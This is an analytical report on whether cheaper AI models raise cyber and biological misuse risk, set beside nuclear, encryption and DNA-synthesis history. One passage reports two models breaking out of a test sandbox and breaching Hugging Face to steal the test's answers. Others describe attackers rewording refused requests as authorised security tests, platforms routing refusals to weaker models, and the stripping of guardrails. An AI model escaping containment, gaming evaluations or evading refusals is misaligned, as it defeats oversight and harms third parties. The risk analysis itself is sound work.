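The study's best-known figure is $1,000, the approximate computing cost of a successful attack on one version of Firefox, not of each flaw or victim. The finished exploit can be used on more visitors for almost nothing until they update Firefox, which has about 200 million users. The figure also excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early tests and building a realistic environment for running the attacks safely. They spent about as much again on Google's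 Chrome without a comparable success. Divided among the six versions that the model defeated, the total is more than $30,000 each. A newcomer might pay between that amount and $1,000 for a first attack and about $1,000 for the next, which is within reach of most criminal groups and many individuals.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much GLM-5.3 added to what a skilled person could already do. GLM-5.3's six successes out of six also can't be compared with Mythos Preview's eight out of 18, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, whereas GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fix in each version. Ament and colleagues warn that their failure with Chrome is weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

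To attack the most recent versions, the model had to find an unpublished flaw as well as read the fixes, and it found the same flaw in every attempt, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the study. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, though nobody has shown that they would fail. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the study, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

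Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, which shortens the gap but leaves days in which a 12-hour attack can be used. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times. An attacker who works out one flaw would then have fewer clues to the next. This should help against attacks that combine flaws revealed by several published fixes, but it would have helped less against the recent attacks in the study, because the model found the unpublished flaw without such clues. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI worries most about routers and phones, whose users often wait weeks or months for an update.

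These results complicate the leadership claim, the idea that leading developers can find and fix flaws before cheap models catch up. Leading developers do seem able to find flaws. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model restricted to a few security specialists, found 81 critical flaws in Firefox that nobody had noticed. Mozilla's engineers had already searched the code with several generations of leading models, so a newer model clearly still added something. But each flaw needs a fix, and in open-source software each fix gives a hint to anyone with a capable open model. Finding more flaws therefore makes users safer eventually, but gives attackers more hints in the meantime. Ament and colleagues do not say which effect is larger.

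### What benchmarks leave out

AISI and CAISI showed that a set of hacking skills found only in closed models in February 2026 was available in free, downloadable models by June. This is good evidence that the skills spread, but we can learn little from it about how much more people can do as a result, because only the testers took part. The two differed greatly in biology, where models that outscored experts on written tests gave novices in a laboratory a small benefit at best.

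The more of the work a model can do by itself, the less its test score tends to overstate what its users could achieve. In the laboratory, a person had to handle the cells and notice when something looked wrong. In the Firefox study, the model did nearly everything after the first instruction and produced a working attack, which is much closer to real harm than a score is. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

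The user's skill still matters. Ament and colleagues designed their study to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but they are researchers who knew what to ask for and could build the necessary environment. The 20 minutes of work Anthropic reported was also done by a specialist. Neither study tested whether a petty criminal with the same model and $1,000 would make any progress.

A trial could measure how much cheap open models help novices, and how much more the newest closed models would help, by giving similar groups the internet alone, a cheap open model, or the newest closed model. The difference between the first two groups would show what the spread of AI has already changed, and any further gain from the closed model would show what limited access to the best models still prevents. Hong and colleagues' trial cannot separate these effects because it compared the best models of the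 time with the internet alone. A larger trial would be expensive. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in their laboratory trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had.

It would also have to be quick. They finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then an open-weight model had almost caught up with GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model their participants had used.

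## Recorded misuse and accidents

Records of real attacks show whether people have misused AI, which tests of a model's abilities cannot. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks with stated or credibly suspected AI use, had 289 entries by 17 November 2026: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. Its editors judged that AI only assisted the human attackers in the 2024 cases, but did much or all of the attack work in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

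The increase coincides with falling prices, but AI systems also became much more capable in these years, and the totals don't distinguish the effects of the two. Judging whether the attacker in a particular case could have done the same thing if capable models had stayed expensive usually requires knowing which model they used, and only 119 of the 289 entries name one.

### Accidents during developers' tests

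In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), OpenAI had switched off the safety guardrails of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unnamed model. It had confined both to a sandbox, a closed computing environment whose only link to the internet was a server for downloading software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Over about four days, they stole credentials, moved through internal systems and copied parts of three sets of solutions, but these were for a different test.

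Falling costs didn't cause this accident, because OpenAI already had the models and could afford to run them. Other laboratories' frontier models have also broken into real organisations during tests, while their developers were running them. These are the kind of accident antirez expects.

Cheap AI helped with the defence. Hugging Face's staff needed to work through more than 17,000 log events to reconstruct the attack, but the leading closed models refused to help because their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own hardware. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) identifies it as GLM-5.2. This only partly supports the shared-tools claim, because the obstacle was refusal rather than price, and a closed model that accepted verified investigators might have worked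 just as well.

### States and criminals using hosted models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign had used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. A state can afford a leading model at almost any price, so low cost probably didn't make this campaign possible. But the method soon spread to people with far less money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it in every class of attacker the company had investigated, and free software now reproduces much of it.

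One group in that investigation, a Russian espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Another group, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about 50 organisations and collected more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month. A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

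Anthropic judges that a year earlier, campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators. If so, AI has increased the number of people who can run them, which is an example of the access effect in crime. But the company's own investigators made this judgement, and they couldn't observe how the same people would have done without AI. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with its more restricted Fable and Mythos models, so keeping the strongest systems from most customers may have prevented such misuse, at least by the users Anthropic could identify.

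The activist paid nothing for a month of computing, having collected API keys that other customers had left exposed. An API key is a password that lets a program use a company's model, and the company bills the key's owner. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, ran attacks for about three weeks on one stolen key. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports on a study by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. One seller offered a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. A reseller advertised GLM models for $0.053 per million input tokens, about a twentieth of the official price of $1.12.

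Some criminals therefore pay less than the official price. A high price may also limit access to a publicly sold model less than it appears to, because thieves can use the model at a customer's expense. The provider can still cancel a stolen key once it notices the misuse.

Some criminals seem content to use hosted models despite this supervision. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes partners of two ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. These partners used commercial models through a hosting service against an estimated 62 organisations, with a person approving each step. When a model refused, the operator usually reworded the request as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model. Refusals apparently didn't hinder these attackers enough to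 make an unrestricted model worth the trouble.

### Attacks with cheap models

The best evidence on cost comes from a hacking campaign that began on 25 September 2026. Forlini, relaying a Reuters report, writes that one hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over the next few weeks and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The DeepSeek and Claude tokens the hacker used cost about $5,000, which is roughly $4 per website targeted or $50 per company breached.

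At ten times the price, the campaign would have cost $50,000, or $500 per breach. That might have deterred a hacker without savings, but probably not an established criminal group. One criminal in Anthropic's investigation sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for a single victim's data. Low prices seem to have mattered most for the number of targets, because at $4 each an attacker can afford to try websites they will probably fail to breach. It is unclear how much of this depended on the cheaper model, since the total combines DeepSeek and Claude.

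A documented attack using DeepSeek alone failed. In Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks describe a Chinese criminal who ran the model through a free AI agent program. The agent found 84 servers running one product, chose a vulnerable one and failed to break in. It then picked a different product and failed again. It did in minutes what would normally take a person many hours, so even an unsuccessful agent makes repeated attempts less work for the attacker.

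Attackers who can try many targets often need only old flaws. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an attacker who used six AI tools to automate the theft of more than 50,000 passwords and other access keys from over 400 organisations. The attacker got in through a flaw that had been public for about a year, so no frontier model was needed to find it. The victims' failure to install a fix mattered more than any gap between the attacker's AI and the defenders'.

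### The wave of October 2026

Security companies began calling October 2026 "Black October". The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* carries a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100% compared with October 2025 or the rest of 2026. Experts attributed much of this to free agent tools such as Artex, a Chinese open-source program that automates break-ins. According to Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet*, attackers used Artex against hundreds of companies and stole data on about 68,000 people from South Korean banks. Artex still needs a model to direct it, so its popularity doesn't show whether the attackers used cheap models or frontier ones.

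In the same month, several researchers, all using AI, found a way to attack PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language outsiders can identify. A team led by an OpenAI initiative wrote the fixes, which came out on 21 October, a day after the public warning. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, the network company Cloudflare then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. As the leadership claim predicts, defenders had found and fixed the flaws before these attempts began, but many websites, including government ones, had to go offline until their owners could install the update.

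Many of the October cases are hard to classify. The Center for AI Safety says nobody has publicly confirmed the suspected use of AI in an attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets. In late November, Canada's government blamed "AI-enabled tools" for a breach of its networks but named neither the attackers nor a model, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Britain's welfare department and the European Commission had also suffered attacks that officials linked to AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said attackers had compromised "some data" (CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026)). Nobody can tell whether cheaper AI was responsible for any of these attacks without knowing which model was used.

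The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued a few weeks before the wave that open models were doing less harm than many people feared. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos had become freely available in April. He largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert 2026), written on 30 October, but admitted to being nervous. He now expected an expensive period of repairs, and he pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards harming anyone. His distinction between more incidents and a new kind of disaster fits the record so far. But his argument relies partly on how little public evidence there is about open models, and there are good reasons for it to be scarce.

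### Biological research with Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The five cases included work on bird flu, poxviruses and toxins. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu experiments. Anthropic's filters kept this person from its more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. It also acknowledged that such research can help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains.

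Low prices probably did not make these cases possible. Some of the work was connected to well-equipped institutions, for which an AI subscription is a minor expense. People with laboratories and training may already be among the N actors who could cause a catastrophe, so a model that helps them may make their work faster or more dangerous without increasing N. The results for novices in the Boston trial are better evidence of whether cheap AI increases N.

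One case does involve the spread of AI to other providers. When Anthropic blocked a grant application about the chikungunya virus, it found that the user was working through an intermediary platform that automatically sent refused requests to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities. A refusal by the model with the strongest safeguards therefore protects people only to the extent that models with weaker ones are less capable.

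### Open models without safeguards

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered by one common method to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later put the number at more than 8,000. The maker of one tool for removing guardrails claims that people have used it to create over 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

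These numbers measure access rather than harm. Many altered models may be versions of the same original, and one person or automated system can download a model repeatedly. Some users have legitimate purposes, such as security research. NPR's evidence of misuse is anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, but the claim doesn't establish that an attack was under way.

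Criminals have a practical reason to prefer open-weight models like GLM and DeepSeek, which anyone can run on rented servers where no AI provider checks requests, keeps logs or bans accounts. In the Bitsight study, mentions of such models rose sharply on criminal forums. These posts show interest, but they don't show how often people use the models this way to carry out attacks.

### Why the record misses private use

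A company that hosts its models can read its own logs, and Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A developer has no such records when others download its model and run it themselves. Investigators often depend on attackers' mistakes or on access to the attackers' machines. They learned about the ransomware partners from a directory left open on the internet, and about the theft from 400 organisations because the security company CloudSEK got into the attacker's infrastructure.

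Differences in detection rates can greatly distort the record. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with private copies, and investigators identify the model in 40% of the hosted cases but only 5% of the private ones. The record would then contain 40 hosted cases and 5 private ones, even though criminals used both equally. These detection rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A small number of recorded attacks with cheap models is therefore weak evidence that cheap models are safe.

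The bias is smaller for attacks that cause obvious damage. If a criminal shut down hundreds of hospitals, the public would know about the attack even if nobody could identify the model. The lack of any such disaster is reasonable evidence that cheap AI has not yet caused one, but much weaker evidence that nobody is preparing one. Someone planning a biological attack with a private model could work for months without harming anyone or doing anything an outsider would notice.

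Other errors may inflate the record. *AI Hacking Incidents* rates only 146 of its 289 cases as confirmed, and 201 rely on one independent publisher. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they report. Better detection of private models would therefore improve the record only if investigators also published enough evidence for others to check.

### What a first major attack would reveal

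*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Predictions are especially useful here because, after an attack, supporters and opponents of open models could each find support for their view in an incomplete record.

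The most useful facts for judging the role of cost would be which model the attackers used and when others could first use a similar one. If they had downloaded a model that matched a closed one released eight months earlier, and the closed model's provider had blocked such requests since its release, that would be strong evidence that diffusion made the attack possible. The eight months would have been the adaptation buffer. If they had instead used a frontier model through its developer's own service, the failure would have been in the developer's supervision, and cheaper copies would have played no part.

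Investigators could also repeat the crucial steps with older and cheaper models. If a free model from two years earlier gave the same help, restricting the newest systems would not have prevented the attack. If no model gave much help, the attackers' own training or materials would explain more of the attack than AI would. These comparisons would require the attackers' exchanges with the model. A hosting company might be able to supply them within hours, but if the attackers ran the model on their own hardware, investigators would have to find that hardware with the records still on it.

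## Historical cases of dangerous technologies that got cheaper

Recorded misuse of cheap AI goes back only a few years. Nuclear weapons, encryption and DNA synthesis got cheaper over decades, and governments tried to limit all three, with very different results.

### Nuclear weapons

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and bomb-makers in practice need at least 80%. Raising the share is called enrichment. According to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, assumes that a state might build a bomb with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

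Toner compared AI to an imaginary bomb that needs less uranium every year, and assumed that real nuclear technology has "fortunately" not developed that way. She is right about the amount of uranium needed. An experienced state can make do with less than 25 kilograms, but nobody can build a bomb from the traces of uranium in a field. However, enriching uranium did become far cheaper.

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One plant there employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, engineers could do the same job with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate lighter uranium from heavier. A centrifuge plant that made enough for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014, it might have cost as little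 as $20 million. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes this comparison from the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp.

Acton's estimate is much higher. He thinks a state would spend at least a few hundred million dollars to develop enrichment on a meaningful scale, even with stolen designs. Kemp seems to be pricing only the plant, while Acton includes the whole effort of learning to build and run one. Estimates of the cost of copying an AI model similarly leave out much of the effort when they count only the final training run.

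Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He studied the history of about twenty national programmes, and he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites Kemp's article as showing that thirteen of the twenty states with enrichment plants built them without outside help.

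Pakistan, which was not one of the thirteen, had an industry too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign assistance, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006). Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s and then bought parts through a network of European businesses. The network later became an exporter, mainly to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

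Libya's order shows that weapon designs were easier to copy and transport than centrifuges. Libya received drawings of almost an entire nuclear weapon, which it reportedly handed to inspectors in two plastic shopping bags. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges with roughly 100 components each, so the network had to produce about a million parts. These parts went by ship, and in October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies had one of the ships diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme that December, before it had enough parts to assemble any of the 10,000 machines.

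An AI model is more like the drawings, because it can be copied and sent without a physical shipment that a navy could intercept. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

Export controls had done little to stop Khan before the seizure. Carnegie Endowment (2006) compares them to a filter set to catch the components officials choose to control. Much of the equipment for Libya's centrifuge workshop was good enough for the job but not necessarily on the control lists. Blackford (2005) found that Malaysia and South Africa had not adequately implemented the controls they had. American intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but other priorities in relations with Pakistan got in the way of stopping him.

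Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than the means to make them. Only nine states have them, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, as summarised in IPS Noticias' *Potencias nucleares modernizan sus arsenales ante creciente tensión militar* (2026). By Acton's count, fourteen states operated enrichment plants in 2016, and about 110 could make some of the non-nuclear components.

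Kemp argues that most capable states stopped by choice. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Such states valued their ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and many seem satisfied to know they could build a weapon if they needed one. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. He counted only nine members known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining, and seven stopped well short of a weapon. Acton thinks the inspections played an important part.

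Technical barriers probably still mattered for some states. Kemp accepts that export controls slow a programme, and he thinks Libya and possibly Iraq struggled because their institutions could not manage the research. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. The political restraint may be weakening. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *국가권력 수단으로 핵무기 다시 부상”···SIPRI, 북·중 등 핵전력 강화 추정* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the treaty's members failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document.

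Toner's premise is therefore only half right. For most industrialised states, cost stopped being the main obstacle to a bomb decades ago, and politics and inspections prevented much of the spread of nuclear weapons that people often think scarce uranium prevented. This makes the nuclear case a more hopeful precedent than she suggests, but mainly for agreements between governments. The world's 200 or so governments have trade, alliances and territory to lose. Terrorist groups don't have these reasons to hold back, but most experts agree that they can't make weapons material themselves, and this is what stops them. A criminal who has downloaded an AI model is already past the equivalent barrier.

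### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors can also compare the amount of uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant with the amount leaving it, and treat a shortfall as a warning, because the quantity stays constant outside a reactor. Stealing an AI model's weights creates no such shortfall, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasise AI's lack of a physical bottleneck in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments could at least control enriched uranium. They add that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear system every few years, whereas a system for AI would constantly erode.

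The nuclear system did need one major repair, partly because the technology got cheaper. Its designers gave inspectors few tools for finding undeclared sites, presumably because they thought a plant for making bomb material was too large to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden an entire weapons programme. The IAEA approved wider inspection powers in 1997, but small centrifuge plants are still probably its hardest technical problem. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain that such a plant can look like any other industrial building and uses about as much power per square metre as a food-service facility, while the older plants used more than 60 times as much. The same could happen with AI, because any method that trains a model with less compute also makes the training easier to hide.

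According to Wood and colleagues, governments can't simply ban centrifuges because they are the cheapest way to make fuel for power stations, yet a plant that fuels one commercial reactor could instead make material for dozens of weapons a year. AI shares this problem, since most of the demand for cheaper AI is also legitimate.

Barnett expects any lasting restraint on AI to require restrictions on research into cheaper methods. The history of laser uranium enrichment suggests that governments may not even examine such research. General Electric acquired the rights to a laser process in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi boasted that a laser plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Those features would also make a secret plant harder to find. Acton recounts that the American nuclear regulator considered the wider proliferation risk somebody else's responsibility,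 and no other part of the executive branch took it up. The only detailed assessment came from the company itself, and reportedly ran to seven pages, including three of its authors' biographies. The regulator licensed the plant in 2012, but by early 2016 the company had still not decided whether to build it.

### Encryption

Encryption, the scrambling of messages so only the intended reader can understand them, is arguably closer to AI than nuclear weapons are. Both encryption and AI are software that requires scarce expertise to design but is very easy to copy. Both have enormous commercial value and attract people who publish their work on principle. Governments could also control both more easily when the necessary computers were expensive.

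In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000, or roughly $1 million in today's money, for each of its bombes, the machines that helped break Germany's Enigma cipher. For decades afterwards, serious work on codes required special equipment or a mainframe computer costing millions. Few organisations outside government could afford either, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) could monitor those that could.

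The government monopoly on strong encryption began to fail in the late 1970s, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published RSA, a method that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. British government mathematicians had discovered the same method a few years earlier and kept it secret. Personal computers were too slow to run RSA comfortably until about the early 1990s, so publication alone didn't give the public strong encryption, and the delay nearly bankrupted the company that sold RSA.

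By then the American government was trying to contain the software. It restricted exports, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the RSA code on T-shirts to show the absurdity of treating a few lines of text as a weapon. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Falling costs made the controls hard to enforce, but the government also gave way because judges objected and businesses needed encryption.

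That outcome was benign largely because encryption favours the defender even as computers get cheaper. Suppose an attacker can break a cipher only by trying every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try but adds very little work for the user. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, ten extra bits restore the old level of protection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If cheap computers had instead made codes easier to break than to strengthen, the failure of those controls would look like a disaster for national security, because anyone with a computer could get into bank accounts and read state secrets.

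AI offers defenders no equivalent of a longer encryption key, because intruders can use it to find the same flaws. So although the history of encryption is good evidence that copyable software tends to spread despite controls, it gives little reason to expect the spread of AI to be harmless.

The comparison with RSA also makes AI look harder to control in its early stages than it is. A few academics could rediscover RSA with pencils and some computer time, but building a frontier model still requires a huge number of chips. Governments therefore know roughly who can build the next one, an advantage they never had with mathematicians. They lose most of that advantage if a developer or a thief publishes the weights.

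### DNA synthesis

After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Congress passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Instructions for biology pose a similar problem, since scientists publish the genetic sequences of viruses for good reasons and nobody can recall them. Governments have instead looked for a way to limit access at a later step, when somebody orders the DNA.

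Companies make DNA to order, one base (chemical letter) at a time. The price of a synthetic gene fell from roughly $10 per base around 2000 to about ten cents by the late 2010s. In 2002 researchers in New York State assembled poliovirus from its published sequence, using pieces of DNA bought by mail order. American government scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. A Canadian team later made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000.

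These were experienced virologists, and cheap DNA did not give others their skills. A lack of money did not stop the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s. It spent millions of dollars on weapons including anthrax, but the anthrax strain it grew was one used in animal vaccines and harmed no one. Cheaper DNA synthesis reduces one expense but does not replace expertise, which AI might supply. The novices in the Boston trial struggled even though they had advice from leading AI models and did not have to pay for their laboratory.

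A company that screens its orders compares each requested genetic sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so it doesn't weaken when AI gets cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening for this reason, along with tracking access to dangerous materials.

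Executive Order 14110, which also set the compute reporting threshold, introduced the American screening requirement for synthetic DNA. The framework, published in 2024, told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen orders. The government later revoked the order, and in May 2025 a new one instructed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework. The framework did not cover customers without federal funding, and American companies have screened those customers' orders largely by choice.

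It is hard to tell how well screening works. There has been no known attack with a synthesised virus, but very few people could have carried one out even if they had the DNA. If AI increases that number, screening will matter more, and so will its gaps, such as companies that don't screen and buyers who own a synthesis machine. Bostrom's proposal to leave synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers would close the second gap but make some ordinary research harder.

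Screening depends on the attacker needing to buy something physical from a company that can refuse to sell it. Software attacks rarely require such a purchase. The hacker who targeted 1,200 websites in the autumn of 2026 needed tokens and an internet connection.

### Automated flaw-finding tools

For cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a comparison with older security tools. A fuzzer feeds a program many odd inputs until one makes it crash, which often reveals a flaw. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program into each of its possible states. For years, such tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Governments did not ban them, and they became standard equipment for defenders. Defenders funded much of their development and could use them more effectively than attackers because they had fuller access to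 their own systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the internet became safe without harm. In its early years, computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and fifteen-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline. Security improved as companies tested their software automatically, delivered fixes more reliably and paid outsiders to report flaws.

Free fuzzers are an encouraging precedent for finding flaws, but a weaker one for exploiting them. A fuzzer produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is exploitable, write the attack and choose a victim. In Epoch AI's Firefox study, GLM-5.3 read the published fixes and built a working attack by itself. AI agents may therefore remove the need for human skill that made the risk from free fuzzers tolerable.

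The NSA's exploit for a Windows flaw is a better precedent for a finished attack tool. The agency had kept the flaw secret for its spying, and hackers obtained the exploit. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the hackers published the exploit in April. In June, Russian military hackers used it to help spread NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine that caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Many organisations had still not installed the fix, though it had been available for three months, which is close to the measured lag of open-weight models.

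### When a comparison with AI holds

Four features explain most of the differences between these cases: whether the technology needs something physical, how easily people can copy it, whom it favours, and how fast its cost fell.

| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Copying | Whom it favours | Speed of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Easy for designs, impossible for material | Attackers | About two decades for basic centrifuges to come within reach of most states |
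| Encryption | Computers, until they became common | Easy | Defenders | About 15 years from RSA's publication to practical home use |
| DNA synthesis | Made-to-order DNA and a laboratory | Easy for sequences, hard for skill | Probably attackers, for engineered pathogens | About a hundredfold in two decades |
| Flaw-finding tools | None | Easy | Defenders, after a difficult period | Free for years |
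| AI models | Chips, mostly for training | Easy once somebody has the weights | Depends on the task | Months for open-weight models to match the frontier |

No single row matches AI, because AI's features change as a model spreads. While only frontier developers have a capability, they depend on scarce chips and governments can identify them, as they can identify states with enrichment plants. Once the weights are public, encryption is the better guide to whether anyone can contain them. The consequences then depend on the task. A model that scans software for flaws may repeat the history of the fuzzer, though NotPetya is a reason to doubt that the difficult period will be short. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, defenders have to rely on the remaining physical steps, where DNA screening can still work.

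Every comparison is weakest on the speed of decline. The price of synthetic genes fell a hundredfold in two decades, or about 1.3-fold a year. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, the compute needed to train an equivalent AI model falls a hundredfold in about two and a half years. The IAEA took six years to approve stronger inspections after the discovery in Iraq. If the sixfold rate lasted that long, the compute needed would fall about 47,000-fold. In 2014, seventeen years after approval, the stronger rules were in force in only 118 of the treaty's 184 non-nuclear states.

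## The record of compute thresholds and export controls

Governments have tried to regulate AI through computing power since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A year later, a US executive order imposed legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Laws in the European Union, California and New York have since done the same. None of these thresholds limits how large a model a developer may train.

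### What each threshold triggers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is a proxy for the legal test of whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which is reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

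A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can try to show that it is not capable enough to do so, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria for this decision, including the model's size and the quality of its training data as well as its compute.

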